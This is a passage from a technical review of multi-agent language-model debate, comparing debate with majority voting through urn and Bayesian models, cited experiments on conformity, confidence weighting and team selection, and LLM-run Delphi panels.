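These series begin after the first exchange, so they omit some of the largest changes. On GSM8K, the first exchange lowered the agents' average accuracy by 9.7 points for Qwen and 8.4 for Llama-3.1-8B. The limit on response length may explain part of both drops. On every benchmark except GSM8K and arithmetic, the first exchange changed Qwen's accuracy by less than two points and Llama's by −2.4 to +6.2 points.

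Flat average accuracy is weak evidence that exchange alone does not raise expected accuracy, because the average would also stay flat if the agents had agreed and stopped changing their answers. In a more direct test, agents that read only some of their peers repeated the same exchange five times from the same starting point. In six such comparisons on formal logic, average accuracy changed by at most 2.3 points.

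If exchange is neutral, corrections and corruptions should balance. Hao and colleagues counted both among agents that switched only after seeing their peers' answers. The two nearly balanced for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus, while GPT-4o had slightly more corrections than corruptions. Exchange was therefore close to neutral, at least on questions where copies of a model disagree.

### Giving some answers more weight

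The proof assumes that every answer counts equally. To see how much unequal treatment could help, Choi and colleagues used the answer key to stop agents from changing correct answers. With five exchanges, Qwen's average over seven benchmarks rose from 70.8% to 82.9%. The answer key isn't available in real use, so they also tried letting agents keep any answer that matched the last majority. With two exchanges, this raised the average from 73.3% to about 76.3%, still just below the 76.9% from a plain vote.

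Confidence is a more practical basis for unequal weights. In the model of Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, each answer adds its author's stated confidence $w$ to the count instead of one. If $W$ is the total confidence of the answers an agent reads and $q$ is the share of it behind the right answer, then

$$\text{new belief} = \frac{S}{S+W}\,p + \frac{W}{S+W}\,q$$

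When agents are more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, $q$ tends to exceed $p$ and belief drifts upwards. Suppose the five agents above always report a confidence of 0.8 when right and 0.4 when wrong. After one exchange, expected belief rises from 60% to 65.5% and the vote's accuracy from 68.3% to 76.2%. But the information behind this gain is already in the confidence scores, which can be used without any exchange. A confidence-weighted vote over the round 0 answers would have been right 91.3% of the time, since two right answers outweigh three wrong ones.

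Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to state their confidence from 0 to 10 and to use other agents' scores, then ran debates among five copies of a model. The trained agents beat an unweighted vote in 15 of 16 comparisons, by up to 6.2 points, but the study did not test a weighted vote. Some of that advantage may come from training on right answers, so a better comparison is with agents trained similarly but without the reward for accurate confidence. When both versions started from a deliberately varied set of answers, the rewarded agents scored higher by about two points on average for Qwen and just over one for Llama.

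One of the debates they print does not fit their model. Five agents had to name the phase of a Moon that sets at noon. Two answered full moon with a combined confidence of 6, two answered waning crescent with a combined confidence of 5, and one gave the right answer, third quarter, with a confidence of 2. Weighting the votes by confidence favours full moon. Yet an agent that had answered full moon switched to third quarter, explaining that the lone agent's reasoning was "particularly strong". It seems to have responded to the argument rather than to the confidence scores.

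### Checking the reasons

An urn cannot find a mistake in a peer's working. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add this ability to the model as a *private critique*. After reading the responses, an agent adds $m$ further counts according to its own judgement of them. If $b$ of these go to the right answer on average, the advantage of the critique is $\delta = b - mp$. When peers' answers count equally and the agent's belief equals its peers' average,

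$$\text{expected new belief} = p + \frac{\delta}{S + m + n}$$

In the example, suppose each agent's critique adds five counts, four of them to the right answer. Then $\delta = 4 - 3 = 1$ and belief rises from 60% to 66.7%. If only two go to the right answer, belief falls to 53.3%. A critique that repeats what the agent already believed has $\delta = 0$ and leaves belief unchanged. To gain from reading reasons, an agent has to be better at judging answers than at producing them. Hao and colleagues' GPT-4o agents showed little sign of this, since seeing reasons made them more willing to adopt both right and wrong answers.

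The gains also shrink with each round, because each new count matters less as the total grows. With the same $\delta$ in every round, the example gains 6.7 points, then 4.0, then 2.9. Meanwhile, the agents read increasingly similar text and their errors become more correlated. Liu and colleagues use these two effects to explain why debates often improve at first and then get worse.

They also trained models to judge competing solutions. Each model answered a maths problem several times, then read one solution with its most common answer and one with its second most common, in random order. It earned a reward if its final answer was correct. The table compares the average accuracy of these models on four sets of competition problems with that of models trained only to answer alone. The large vote used 32 answers on three of the sets and four answers on the other.

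| Model and training | Vote of five | Debate of five, one exchange | Large vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, alone | 32.8 | 33.6 | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, with debate | 34.1 | 35.8 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, alone | 52.8 | 52.9 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, with debate | 54.2 | 57.7 | 60.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, alone | 54.2 | 53.6 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, with debate | 56.7 | 61.6 | 65.0 |

Debate barely helped Qwen3-8B before training, but after training it gained 4.9 points over a vote on the same agents' first answers. This is good evidence that exchange doesn't always leave expected accuracy unchanged. It doesn't show that debate is the best use of the computation, because five agents with one exchange write ten answers, and Liu and colleagues report no vote of ten. Their small vote used fewer answers, and their large vote mostly used more.

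### Neighbours with different beliefs

The premise that an agent's belief equals its neighbours' average fails in sparse debates. Choi and colleagues describe four agents in a ring, each reading itself and two neighbours. All start with one count for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, and only one agent answers correctly. After reading these answers, that agent and its neighbours each have a 40% belief in the right answer, while the agent opposite has 20%. In the next exchange, the opposite agent's expected belief rises to 25%, and that of the successful agent's two neighbours falls to 37.5%. These changes cancel out, so the team's expected average stays at 35%.

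Exchange can raise or lower a mixed team's expected accuracy, depending on which members change their beliefs more easily. Suppose an expert has nine counts for the right answer and one against, and a novice has one of each. If both read both answers, the expert's expected belief in the right answer falls from 90% to 86.7% and the novice's rises from 50% to 60%, so the average rises from 70% to 73.3%. If the expert instead has counts of 1.8 and 0.2 and the novice has five of each, they start with the same beliefs, but the expert now changes its belief more easily than the novice, and the average falls to 66.7%. The first case is the mechanism behind the gains that Becker and colleagues found in groups of people.

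### What the agents learn from an answer

The urn update uses Bayes' rule to estimate how often the team gives each answer, not which answer is true. An agent could instead assume that two options are equally likely and that each of the five answers is independently right 60% of the time. It should then choose the majority answer, which will be right 68.3% of the time instead of 60%. If all five agents do this, they agree unanimously, but a vote among them is still right 68.3% of the time. Exchange can therefore make every agent as accurate as the vote without improving the vote. If each answer is actually right only 40% of the time, the same rule lowers each agent's accuracy to 31.7%.

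Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, reach a more optimistic conclusion from a different model. Their agents try to infer a *latent concept*, meaning the right way to understand the question, and use their peers' responses as evidence about it. With one true and one false concept, the rule is

$$\text{new odds of the true concept} = \text{old odds} \times \prod_j \frac{P(\text{response } j \mid \text{true concept})}{P(\text{response } j \mid \text{false concept})}$$

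The theorem that debate beats a vote over the initial answers is derived from the assumptions that the true concept fits the question better and leads to right answers more often than other concepts do, that responses are independent once the concept is fixed, and that at least one initial response fits the true concept best.

The proof relies on the claim that a set of responses with at least one good response always leads to a better answer than a set with none. Under the rule above, this claim is false in general. Suppose the old odds favour the true concept by 2 to 1. One response is four times as likely under the true concept, and four others are each four times as likely under the false one. The new odds are $2 \times 4 / 4^4 = 1/32$, so the agent gives the true concept a probability of 3%. Five uninformative responses would have left it at 67%. A single right answer has to be unusually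 convincing to outweigh several wrong ones. In Hao and colleagues' test with constructed peers, one right peer out of four was seldom convincing enough.

Hu and colleagues also found mixed results. Teams of seven small or mid-sized models judged answers and solved reasoning problems in debates of up to ten rounds. Debate beat the vote in 15 of 22 comparisons, lost in six and tied in one. Gemini-2.0-Flash gained on all six datasets, by up to 4.1 points, while Llama-3.1-8B lost 7.8 points on one of them.

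In *Multi-LLM Debate*, Estornell and Liu had earlier used the same kind of model to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. If many responses reflect one concept, their ratios multiply until they outweigh both the other responses and the question. With identical agents, the chance that a round changes the favoured concept approaches zero as the team grows. Debate then just confirms the majority view, which is fine when the majority is right. But if the agents share a misconception, the model predicts that final accuracy falls as more of them hold it, and adding agents trained on similar data would not help.

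Estornell and Liu showed models 11 responses and varied how many gave the same randomly chosen answer. The more responses gave that answer, the more likely the models were to repeat it. They then tried to weaken the majority's influence by selecting relevant, varied responses and having a model find and correct misconceptions in them before agents read them. With six agents, this raised GPT-3.5's score on high-school MMLU questions from 74% to 79% and Llama-3's on arithmetic from 33% to 48%. They compared the method with ordinary debate and single models, but not with a vote. The corrections also require extra model calls.

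Conformity may also have a tipping point, which the urn lacks. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) uses a model from physics to predict that a team shifts abruptly to a shared bias once conformity passes a threshold. The threshold depends on the models' initial bias and on the randomness of their answers.

### What is left to experiment

Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* that the pessimistic and optimistic theorems are compatible, because debate is neutral when agents are interchangeable and corrective when one contributes an informative answer that the others can recognise. This distinction is sensible, but differences between agents only remove the guarantee of neutrality. They can also make a team worse, as the stubborn novice does. The paper's proof that debate helps assumes that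 seeing a right answer raises an agent's accuracy by a fixed amount, and that discussion does no harm on average when no peer has the right answer.

Choi and colleagues prove that adding up interchangeable answers gives an agent no expected gain, however many rounds it continues. Whether a real team does better depends on its models, for example on whether they are more confident when right and whether they can recognise a sound argument for an answer they rejected. These properties cannot be derived mathematically, and they probably differ between tasks. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026), three copies of one model judged whether given evidence supported a claim. Across six benchmarks, the panel ranged from 8.5 points better than a single agent to 4.4 points worse, with two reliable gains and one reliable loss. The single agent was a different variant of the model, so the comparison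 cannot isolate the effect of debate, but the panel's second-round arguments added little new.

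## Conditions under which exchange improves the group's answer

An exchange can correct a wrong majority only if someone proposes the right answer and the group then recognises it. No one proposes it if all the members make the same mistake, and a team that always follows its majority won't recognise it. In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) base their defence of debate on these two requirements and calculate how well a team must recognise the right answer for debate to beat a vote.

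### The balance of gains and losses

Suppose a team votes on its round 0 answers. On a share $v$ of the questions the vote is right. On a share $h$, the recoverable headroom, the vote is wrong but at least one agent has the right answer. On the remaining share $u$, nobody has it. After the debate, the team recovers a share $R$ of the headroom, finds the right answer to a share $I$ of the questions where nobody had it, and loses a share $L$ of those the vote got right. Then

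$$\text{gain over the vote} = hR + uI - vL$$

Suppose a vote gets 70 of 100 questions right. On another 12 a minority has the right answer, and on the remaining 18 nobody does. If debate recovers half of the 12, solves 5% of the 18 and spoils 5% of the 70, the team gains $6 + 0.9 - 3.5 = 3.4$ questions. If it recovers only a quarter of the 12, the gain shrinks to $3 + 0.9 - 3.5 = 0.4$, and below about 22% debate does worse than the vote alone. Because the vote already gets most questions right, in this example each extra percentage point of right answers spoiled cancels almost six points of recovery.

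The identity holds for any way of revising answers, including agents reconsidering alone, so it cannot show that peers caused a gain. It also uses as its baseline a vote over the debaters' first answers, which takes much less compute than the debate.

### Debate against a vote of twenty

To make the test fairer, Zhao and colleagues compared four debating copies of a model with a vote over 20 separate answers from the same model. The debaters had written 16 answers by the end of the third exchange, though they had also read each other's. The questions came from two sets of competition maths problems, GPQA and five subjects in MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU.

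Debate averaged 74.8% and the vote 71.6% with Qwen3-4B, compared with 60.1% and 58.2% with OLMo-3-7B. These are among the few results that favour debate at a roughly equal number of answers, but its lead is less certain than these averages suggest. They give each of the eight sets equal weight, although one has 739 questions and five have only 60. If every question counts equally, debate's lead falls to 2.0 points with Qwen and 0.5 with OLMo. One of the small sets, about morality, accounts for 2.5 of the original 3.2-point lead with Qwen, because debate scored 50% on it and the vote 30%. When Zhao and colleagues ran the debates five more times, debate averaged 67.7% on the same 60 questions, a change far larger than the variation between those five runs. They did not rerun the vote, whose score might have changed just as much.

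### Choosing agents for complementary answers

If headroom limits what debate can gain, a team should include agents that solve different questions. Zhao and colleagues made such agents by adding small random changes to a model's weights. They created 500 variants of Qwen and 300 of OLMo, then picked teams of four from these.

Zhao and colleagues built a team of four variants by adding one at a time, each time taking the one that solved the most practice questions the team still missed. They used this method because the four most accurate variants could all solve the same questions. Suppose that, out of ten practice questions, variant A solves the first seven, B the first six and C only the last three. A and B are the two most accurate variants, but they solve only seven questions between them, while A and C solve all ten.

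That method needs an answer key. A second version, which works without one, scores each answer by how many of the other variants gave it, then picks a team in which someone gives a popular answer to as many questions as possible. However, it can't identify right answers that are unpopular, which are the ones a debate is supposed to preserve.

In five matched runs, teams chosen with the answer key beat ordinary debate by 1.5 points with Qwen and 2.0 with OLMo, and teams chosen by popularity beat it by 1.1 and 1.0. Two of the four confidence intervals barely exclude zero, and none includes the uncertainty from which questions were on the test. The extra coverage was also modest. On 300 maths problems not used in the selection, at least one member of the team chosen with the key was right on 283, compared with 278 for the four most accurate variants. Testing the Qwen variants took 27 to 110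 hours of GPU time per benchmark, enough to run a great many votes instead.

Zhao and colleagues also used competition maths to choose teams, then tested them on 300 MMLU-Redux questions. Converting their results into numbers of questions shows where the gains came from.

| Model and selection method | Right by first vote | Headroom | Recovered | Newly found | Spoiled | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
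| Qwen3-4B, answer key | 226 | 25 | 12 | 1 | 9 | 230 |
| Qwen3-4B, popularity | 217 | 35 | 16 | 2 | 6 | 229 |
| OLMo-3-7B, answer key | 162 | 46 | 12 | 1 | 6 | 169 |
| OLMo-3-7B, popularity | 166 | 44 | 16 | 2 | 9 | 175 |

Almost all the gains were recoveries. Debate hardly ever produced a right answer that nobody had proposed, at least on multiple-choice questions. The OLMo teams had more headroom than the Qwen teams but recovered a smaller share of it. In the second row, debate gained 12 questions, three times as many as in the first, but the team finished one question behind the first row because its initial vote was worse.

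### What the exchange contributes

The teams chose their final answers by vote, with an AI judge to break ties, so some of the gain might have come from the judge. To check, Zhao and colleagues applied the same procedure to the answers from every round, using four Qwen teams and five benchmarks. Accuracy was 76.5% for the round 0 answers, 78.3% after two exchanges and 78.5% after three, then fell slightly. The judge therefore explains little of the improvement.

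Over five exchanges, the share of questions with unanimous answers rose from 66% to 96%, and headroom fell from 7.9% to 1.1%. Some minorities with the right answer persuaded the other agents, but some gave in, so the share of questions on which at least one agent was right fell from 84.0% to 79.3%.

The experiment has no self-reflection control, which is a serious gap, because part of the two-point gain may need no peers at all.

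Zhao and colleagues tested recognition directly in a separate experiment. For each model, they took 50 questions from GPQA and 50 from MMLU-Redux on which the first answers included both right and wrong ones, then varied what an agent read from its peers. Three short messages in favour of the right answer raised average accuracy from 32.5% to 65.5%. This result alone shows only that peer messages can sway the models, since an agent that believed any message would also have improved.

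The more informative comparison used right and wrong arguments of equal length, with the stated answers removed. In both models and on both benchmarks, the right argument raised the odds of the right answer by more than the wrong argument lowered them. This is some evidence that the agents respond to the quality of an argument. It is limited because the agents were right on only about a third of these questions without help, so they may have had more room to improve than to get worse.

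Recognition can also fail where headroom exists. On one set of competition maths problems, all four OLMo teams had between 3.3 and 6.3 points of headroom but finished below their first vote.

### What debaters have reason to say

Two agents that disagree on a yes-or-no question automatically meet the first requirement, because one of them must be right. The outcome then depends on whether they recognize which one. Chen and colleagues, who trace debate's failures to the agents' incentives, studied this case with pairs of different models judging whether a GPT-4 response contained an error. If each pair had always settled on the right verdict when either model had it, the pair would have made 18% to 77% fewer errors than its better model alone, depending on the pair and task.

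The theory has two debaters and a judge who has already read both first responses. The judge combines all the evidence perfectly by Bayes' rule, and no single message can be infinitely persuasive. Three propositions follow, one for each goal the debaters might have.

If the debaters want only to win, the judge may learn nothing from the debate. If the judge ignores what they write, neither debater has a reason to be informative, and if their messages are uninformative, the judge is right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. It is the worst case, and Chen and colleagues accept that competitive debate can also settle into a more informative pattern, as it did in earlier experiments.

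The theory assumes that debaters who want to agree pass on to the judge only the points they agree about. A perfect judge never does better with part of a discussion than with all of it, and does worse whenever the missing disagreement would have changed the verdict.

If the debaters want to reduce uncertainty about the answer, a perfect judge cannot do worse by listening to them, since it could always ignore them. Chen and colleagues add that any new information makes the judge strictly more accurate, but this is wrong. A judge that is 90% sure of its verdict may become 95% or 85% sure, with equal probability. Its verdict is the same in both cases, and its average chance of error is still 10%.

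In this theory, collaborative debate is at least as good as consensus-seeking debate, which is at least as good as competitive debate. This ranking depends partly on the definitions, which assess competitive debate at its worst equilibrium and the other two at their best. A prompt that asks for honesty also does not give a model the goal that the theory assumes, and a longer discussion can mislead an actual judge. The theory is more useful for explaining how debates go wrong than for proving that one protocol is better.

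The protocol they built from it works as follows:

1. Two different models each examine the response. If their verdicts match, that is the answer and no debate takes place.
2. If they disagree, each defends its verdict, but with instructions to seek the truth. It has to test both positions, quote evidence, adopt the other side's valid points, admit a possible weakness in its own case and state its confidence.
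3. A script marks whether each quotation matches the source word for word.
4. A judge, which is the same model as the first debater, reads the discussion and decides.

The main measure is the F2 score, which counts missed errors more heavily than false alarms. If $P$ is the share of flagged responses that contain an error and $r$ is the share of errors that the agents flag, then $F_2 = 5Pr/(4P + r)$. The table gives scores out of 100, averaged over ten runs.

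| Debaters (the first also judges) | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.1-70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o mini and Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Collaborative debate scored higher than the other two protocols with every pair of models, and higher than the better single model with three of the four pairs. Voting with both GPT-4o mini and Llama levelled off at about 82, even with 28 model calls. Using different models seems essential, since two copies of GPT-4o mini scored 80.9 with collaborative debate and 82.2 without it. The specific instructions mattered less. Removing the quotation check, the confidence statement and the admission of a weakness lowered one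 pair's score only from 86.2 to 85.6.

The use of F2 as the measure casts doubt on all of these results. About 62% of the responses contain an error, so a detector that flagged every response would have $P = 0.62$ and $r = 1$, for an F2 score of about 89, which is higher than any team's score in the table. A higher score could therefore mean that the agents had become more willing to flag errors without getting better at telling good responses from bad.

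The F1 score, which gives precision and recall equal weight, is a partial check. In a single run of GPT-4o mini with Llama, it was 76.3 for collaborative debate, 76.1 for consensus-seeking debate, 74.3 for a vote and 60.1 for competitive debate. Flagging everything as an error would score about 77, so the evidence that collaboration helps agents recognise errors is weak. The much lower score for competitive debate still counts against it.

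### Dividing the work

In the experiments above, every agent tackles the whole question. On longer tasks, a team can also split the work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with several kinds of team on six benchmarks that require many steps and tool use. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and gave each arrangement the same overall budget.

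*Independent* agents worked separately, and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. *Centralised* teams had a coordinator that assigned parts of the task and checked the results. *Decentralised* teams discussed the task until they reached a consensus. The table gives approximate success rates on five of the benchmarks, averaged over the models.

| Benchmark | One agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
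|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial research) | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32% | 21% | 32% | 35% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 63% | 56% | 62% | 66% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52% | 44% | 51% | 49% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% |

The study can show when working as a team beats working alone. It has no voting condition, so the poor results of its independent teams are not evidence against independent voting.

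Financial research is easy to divide among agents. One can read the news about a merger while another goes through company filings and a third looks at the effect on operations, and a coordinator can combine their findings. By contrast, the actions in a PlanCraft task mostly have to be done in order. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and finished in three steps. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and used its budget on messages the task hardly needed.

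Kim and colleagues also propose that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. They report that this rule fitted 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Other results fit it less well. Decentralised teams improved on a single agent's 63% in WorkBench, while centralised teams scored 28% on Terminal-Bench, where a single agent scored 34%, well below the cut-off. The statistical effect behind the rule is also no longer significant after a correction for similarity among results on the same benchmark. A separate baseline effect survives the correction, but it shows only that teams tend to succeed where single agents do.

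In *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a summary of an earlier version of the study, Kim and Liu (2026) wrote that the study's statistical model identifies the best arrangement for 87% of unseen tasks. In the revised paper, this figure refers to unseen configurations of benchmarks used to fit the model. Success rates on a new benchmark were much harder to predict.

The revised paper also separates "error amplification" from the failure rate. Error amplification is an estimate, based on token counts, of the extra work that coordination failures cause, and it is 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised teams. Independent teams failed about 1.2 times as often as single agents (on 63.0% of tasks, compared with 53.4%), not 17 times as often.

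Mixing models helped these teams less than it helped Chen and colleagues' debaters. On BrowseComp-Plus, centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams of the stronger model, while decentralised mixed teams scored 2.0 points higher. A weaker member can supply an answer that the others lack, but in these teams it also had to do part of the task.

### Answers that can be checked

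Agents should recognize a right answer most easily when it is simple to check once proposed. The agent-scaling study offers some support for this. Teams whose agents could verify each other's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents on average, and 31.4% fewer on financial research, where the answers are mostly structured numbers. On web research, where agents had few ways to confirm what they found, exchanging information was not reliably linked to better results. But teams failed on PlanCraft even though its recipes are also easy to check, because a single agent could already see what it needed.

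Zhao and colleagues' results for ordinary Qwen debates allow a second comparison. The net gain in this table is the number of questions the team got right after five exchanges minus the number it got right in its first vote.

| Benchmark | Questions | Headroom | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 300 | 6 | 0 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 474 | 15 | 4 |
| AMC12 (competition maths) | 739 | 24 | 14 |
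| MMLU-Redux | 300 | 24 | 12 |
| GPQA | 346 | 71 | 16 |

GPQA had by far the most headroom, but debate turned only a small part of it into a gain. Its answers are hard even for experts to verify. Some of the headroom also probably came from lucky guesses, because four agents choosing at random among four options would include the right one 68% of the time, about as often as these four did. The maths results do not fit a simple rule, however, since the net gain ranged from nothing to more than half of the headroom.

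Checking also has to outweigh the influence of a majority, since a lone correct peer seldom prevailed in Hao and colleagues' experiment. An agent has much more reason to side with one peer against three if it can test the answer itself, by substituting it into an equation or running a program, than if it can only compare how convincing the arguments sound.

A good check also weakens the case for debate, because a team that can verify answers easily and reliably can check the independent answers and select correct ones that a vote would miss, without any exchange. Zhao and colleagues' judge examined the round-0 answers only when the vote was tied, which happened on about 9% of questions, so their experiment does not show how much of debate's gain a judge could have achieved by checking those answers whenever they disagreed.

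## Delphi and other ways to limit social influence

A group can keep some of the benefits of exchange with less conformity if somebody controls what its members learn about one another, and when. Delphi, which researchers at the American institute RAND developed in the 1950s, does this for panels of human experts. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, presented it as a way to get the most reliable consensus from a panel. It usually works like this:

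1. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone.
2. A facilitator collects the answers, removes the names and summarises the estimates and the reasons for them.
3. Each expert reads the summary and answers again.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a few rounds.
5. The facilitator reports a statistic, often the median of the last answers, as the group's answer. Nobody has to agree to it.

*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version of Delphi with four questionnaires. Experts whose answers fall outside the middle half of the range are asked to defend or reconsider them.

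According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, seven experts in the original Delphi experiment estimated how many Hiroshima-sized bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and their last from 167 to 360. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) likewise reports that opinions usually converged strongly from round to round.

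### What each feature removes

*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) focuses on three problems of ordinary meetings: dominant members, irrelevant talk and group pressure. Delphi's features address them to different degrees.

| Feature | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Private first answers | The influence of whoever speaks first, so no cascade can start before the exchange | Errors that the members already share |
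| Anonymity | Deference to rank and fear of ridicule | The pull of the other answers as evidence |
| Controlled feedback | Domination by the most talkative, and irrelevant talk | The facilitator's choice of what to pass on |
| Repeated rounds | Nothing, but they let members correct mistakes | A new chance to conform each time |
| A statistical group answer | The need for unanimity | Any drift that has happened by the last round |

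Anonymity probably reduces conformity less than its prominence in Delphi suggests. It removed only about a sixth of the errors in Deutsch and Gerard's version of the Asch experiment, and Delphi also tells every member where the middle of the group lies. Asking only the outliers to justify their answers adds to the pressure to conform, because they can avoid that work by moving towards the middle.

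### Convergence without accuracy

Experiments with people mostly favour Delphi. In Rowe and Wright's review *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (2001), Delphi groups beat ordinary meetings in five studies and lost in one. In 12 studies they beat the plain average of people who never interacted, and in two they lost to it. This second comparison is the human counterpart of debate against voting, and its results favoured exchange more than those of most experiments on models. But these counts do not show how large the gains were, and many of the studies tested students on general-knowledge questions rather than experts on forecasts. Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974) called conventional Delphi "unreliable and scientifically unvalidated".

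A long-standing objection is that members may drift towards the median without learning anything. Such drift would narrow the range of guesses without making the median more accurate. Suppose five experts guess 20, 30, 40, 70 and 100, and the truth is 70. The facilitator reports the median, 40, and everyone moves halfway towards it, to 30, 35, 40, 55 and 70. The range halves, but the median stays at 40. With an odd number of experts, the median stays the same however far each of them moves, as long as nobody goes past it. If instead the expert who guessed 30 reads a good argument and switches to 70, while the others keep their original guesses, the median becomes 70.

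When panel members see only the median, they can move toward it without crossing it, which makes the panel look more certain but leaves its median answer the same. The mean, however, improves if the more accurate members move less than the others, as they did in Becker and colleagues' networks. Rowe and Wright recommended sharing members' reasons as well as averages, which gives members some cause to cross the median.

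### Delphi with language models

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) give every role to a language model. Five copies of one model form the panel, each with a persona such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. Another model call acts as mediator. It reports the spread of the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values, without naming panelists or recommending a number. The panelists then revise their estimates.

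Lorenz and Fritz tested the estimates on three cybersecurity benchmarks whose results they knew. They hid one AI agent's success rate, showed the panel the other agents' rates and asked it to estimate the missing one. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Guessing the mean of the other agents | GPT-5.1 panel | Claude Opus 4.1 panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 12.3 | 5.7 | 6.1 |
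| Cybench | 20.0 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| CyberGym | 16.7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

These are good estimates, but Delphi's feedback did not contribute to them. Lorenz and Fritz measured accuracy against known answers only on the benchmarks, where they averaged a single round of five separate answers, with no mediator and no revision. They used two rounds only to repeat three studies of human experts, where the truth is unknown. In one of these, about the chance that an attacker with AI help develops working malware, GPT-5.1's panel differed from one human panel by 5.0 points on average, while the two human panels differed by 16.6. This agreement is impressive, but it does not show which panel was right or whether the second round helped.

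In a study of ransomware, the second round brought personas on the same model closer together but hardly narrowed the gap between models. Personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points per task in the first round and by 0.5 after mediation, while the same persona on two different models differed by 4.8 points before mediation and 4.4 after. Because the two models' panels still disagreed, at least one of them was converging on a wrong number.

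In one case, the exchange moved an Opus panelist away from the reading of the question that the researchers intended. The briefing stated that victims pay in 30% of successful attacks and that the average payment is $550,000. The researchers wanted an estimate of the amount paid when victims do pay. Four of the five Opus panelists multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000, while the fifth estimated $575,000. The mediator reported a mean of $254,000 and noted that one expert was notably higher. The fifth panelist then cut its estimate to $275,000, explaining that it was an outlier and "should moderate downward". GPT-5.1's panel split four to one in the same way, but its outlier kept its estimate and correctly guessed that the others had factored in the probability of payment.

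The majority's mistake was partly understandable, because the question's wording also fitted their reading. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded it, all ten panelists' first estimates were within 6% of $550,000. The wide gap in the first round was the best clue that the original question was flawed, but the exchange nearly erased that gap in the Opus panel. Lorenz and Fritz advise users to judge uncertainty by the first-round spread and the disagreement between different models, not by the final spread.

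In an earlier study, *An LLM-Based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution*, Bertolotti and Mari (2025) ran five rounds with GPT-4o-mini and argued that bandwagon effects are negligible among models because models do not differ in strength of personality. That argument fails because a model can conform without a forceful colleague, as the Opus panelist did after reading a summary that called one estimate notably higher.

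### Hiding who said what

Delphi's panelists still know which estimate is their own. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) hid this from the agents as well. In their standard prompt, an agent reads its own last response, labelled as its own, and then a peer's. In the anonymised prompt, it reads both responses in random order, as the opinions of two unnamed agents.

They extended their urn model of debate by letting an agent weigh its own response and its peer's differently. Suppose the two disagree. Let $\alpha_{\text{own}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{peer}}$ be the agent's counts for the two answers, $w_{\text{own}}$ and $w_{\text{peer}}$ the weights it gives to the two responses, and $Z$ the total count afterwards. Then

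$$P(\text{adopts peer's answer}) - P(\text{keeps own}) = \frac{(\alpha_{\text{peer}} - \alpha_{\text{own}}) + (w_{\text{peer}} - w_{\text{own}})}{Z}$$

An agent with three counts for its own answer and two for its peer's leans towards its own. If it gives the peer's response a weight of 3 and its own a weight of 1, it ends with five counts for the peer's answer and four for its own. With equal weights of 2, it would have ended with four for the peer's answer and five for its own.

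Among copies of one model, differences in belief cancel out on average, so a consistent preference for the peer must come from the labels. The table shows what agents did when they disagreed with a single peer on professional medicine questions.

| Model | Adopted peer's answer, labelled | Kept own, labelled | Adopted peer's answer, anonymised | Kept own, anonymised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.3% | 39.2% | 39.2% | 54.9% |
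| Mistral-7B | 40.4% | 48.6% | 40.8% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.9% | 27.4% | 49.8% | 47.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80.0% | 19.2% | 51.2% | 48.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 61.8% | 38.2% | 50.9% | 47.3% |

Across five models and four benchmarks, identity labels pushed agents towards the peer's answer in 18 of 20 combinations. For Qwen2.5-32B on the medical questions, anonymising the answers led to a 64% drop in the rate at which a wrong peer turned an agent's right answer wrong, but only a 15% drop in the rate at which a right peer corrected a wrong one.

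Yet overall accuracy barely changed in the three models that Choi and colleagues checked. Both rates cover only agents that disagree with their peer, so even a large improvement in these rates may have little effect on overall accuracy. The theory also predicts little change, because giving agents' answers different weights does not alter expected accuracy if all the agents are equally likely to be right.

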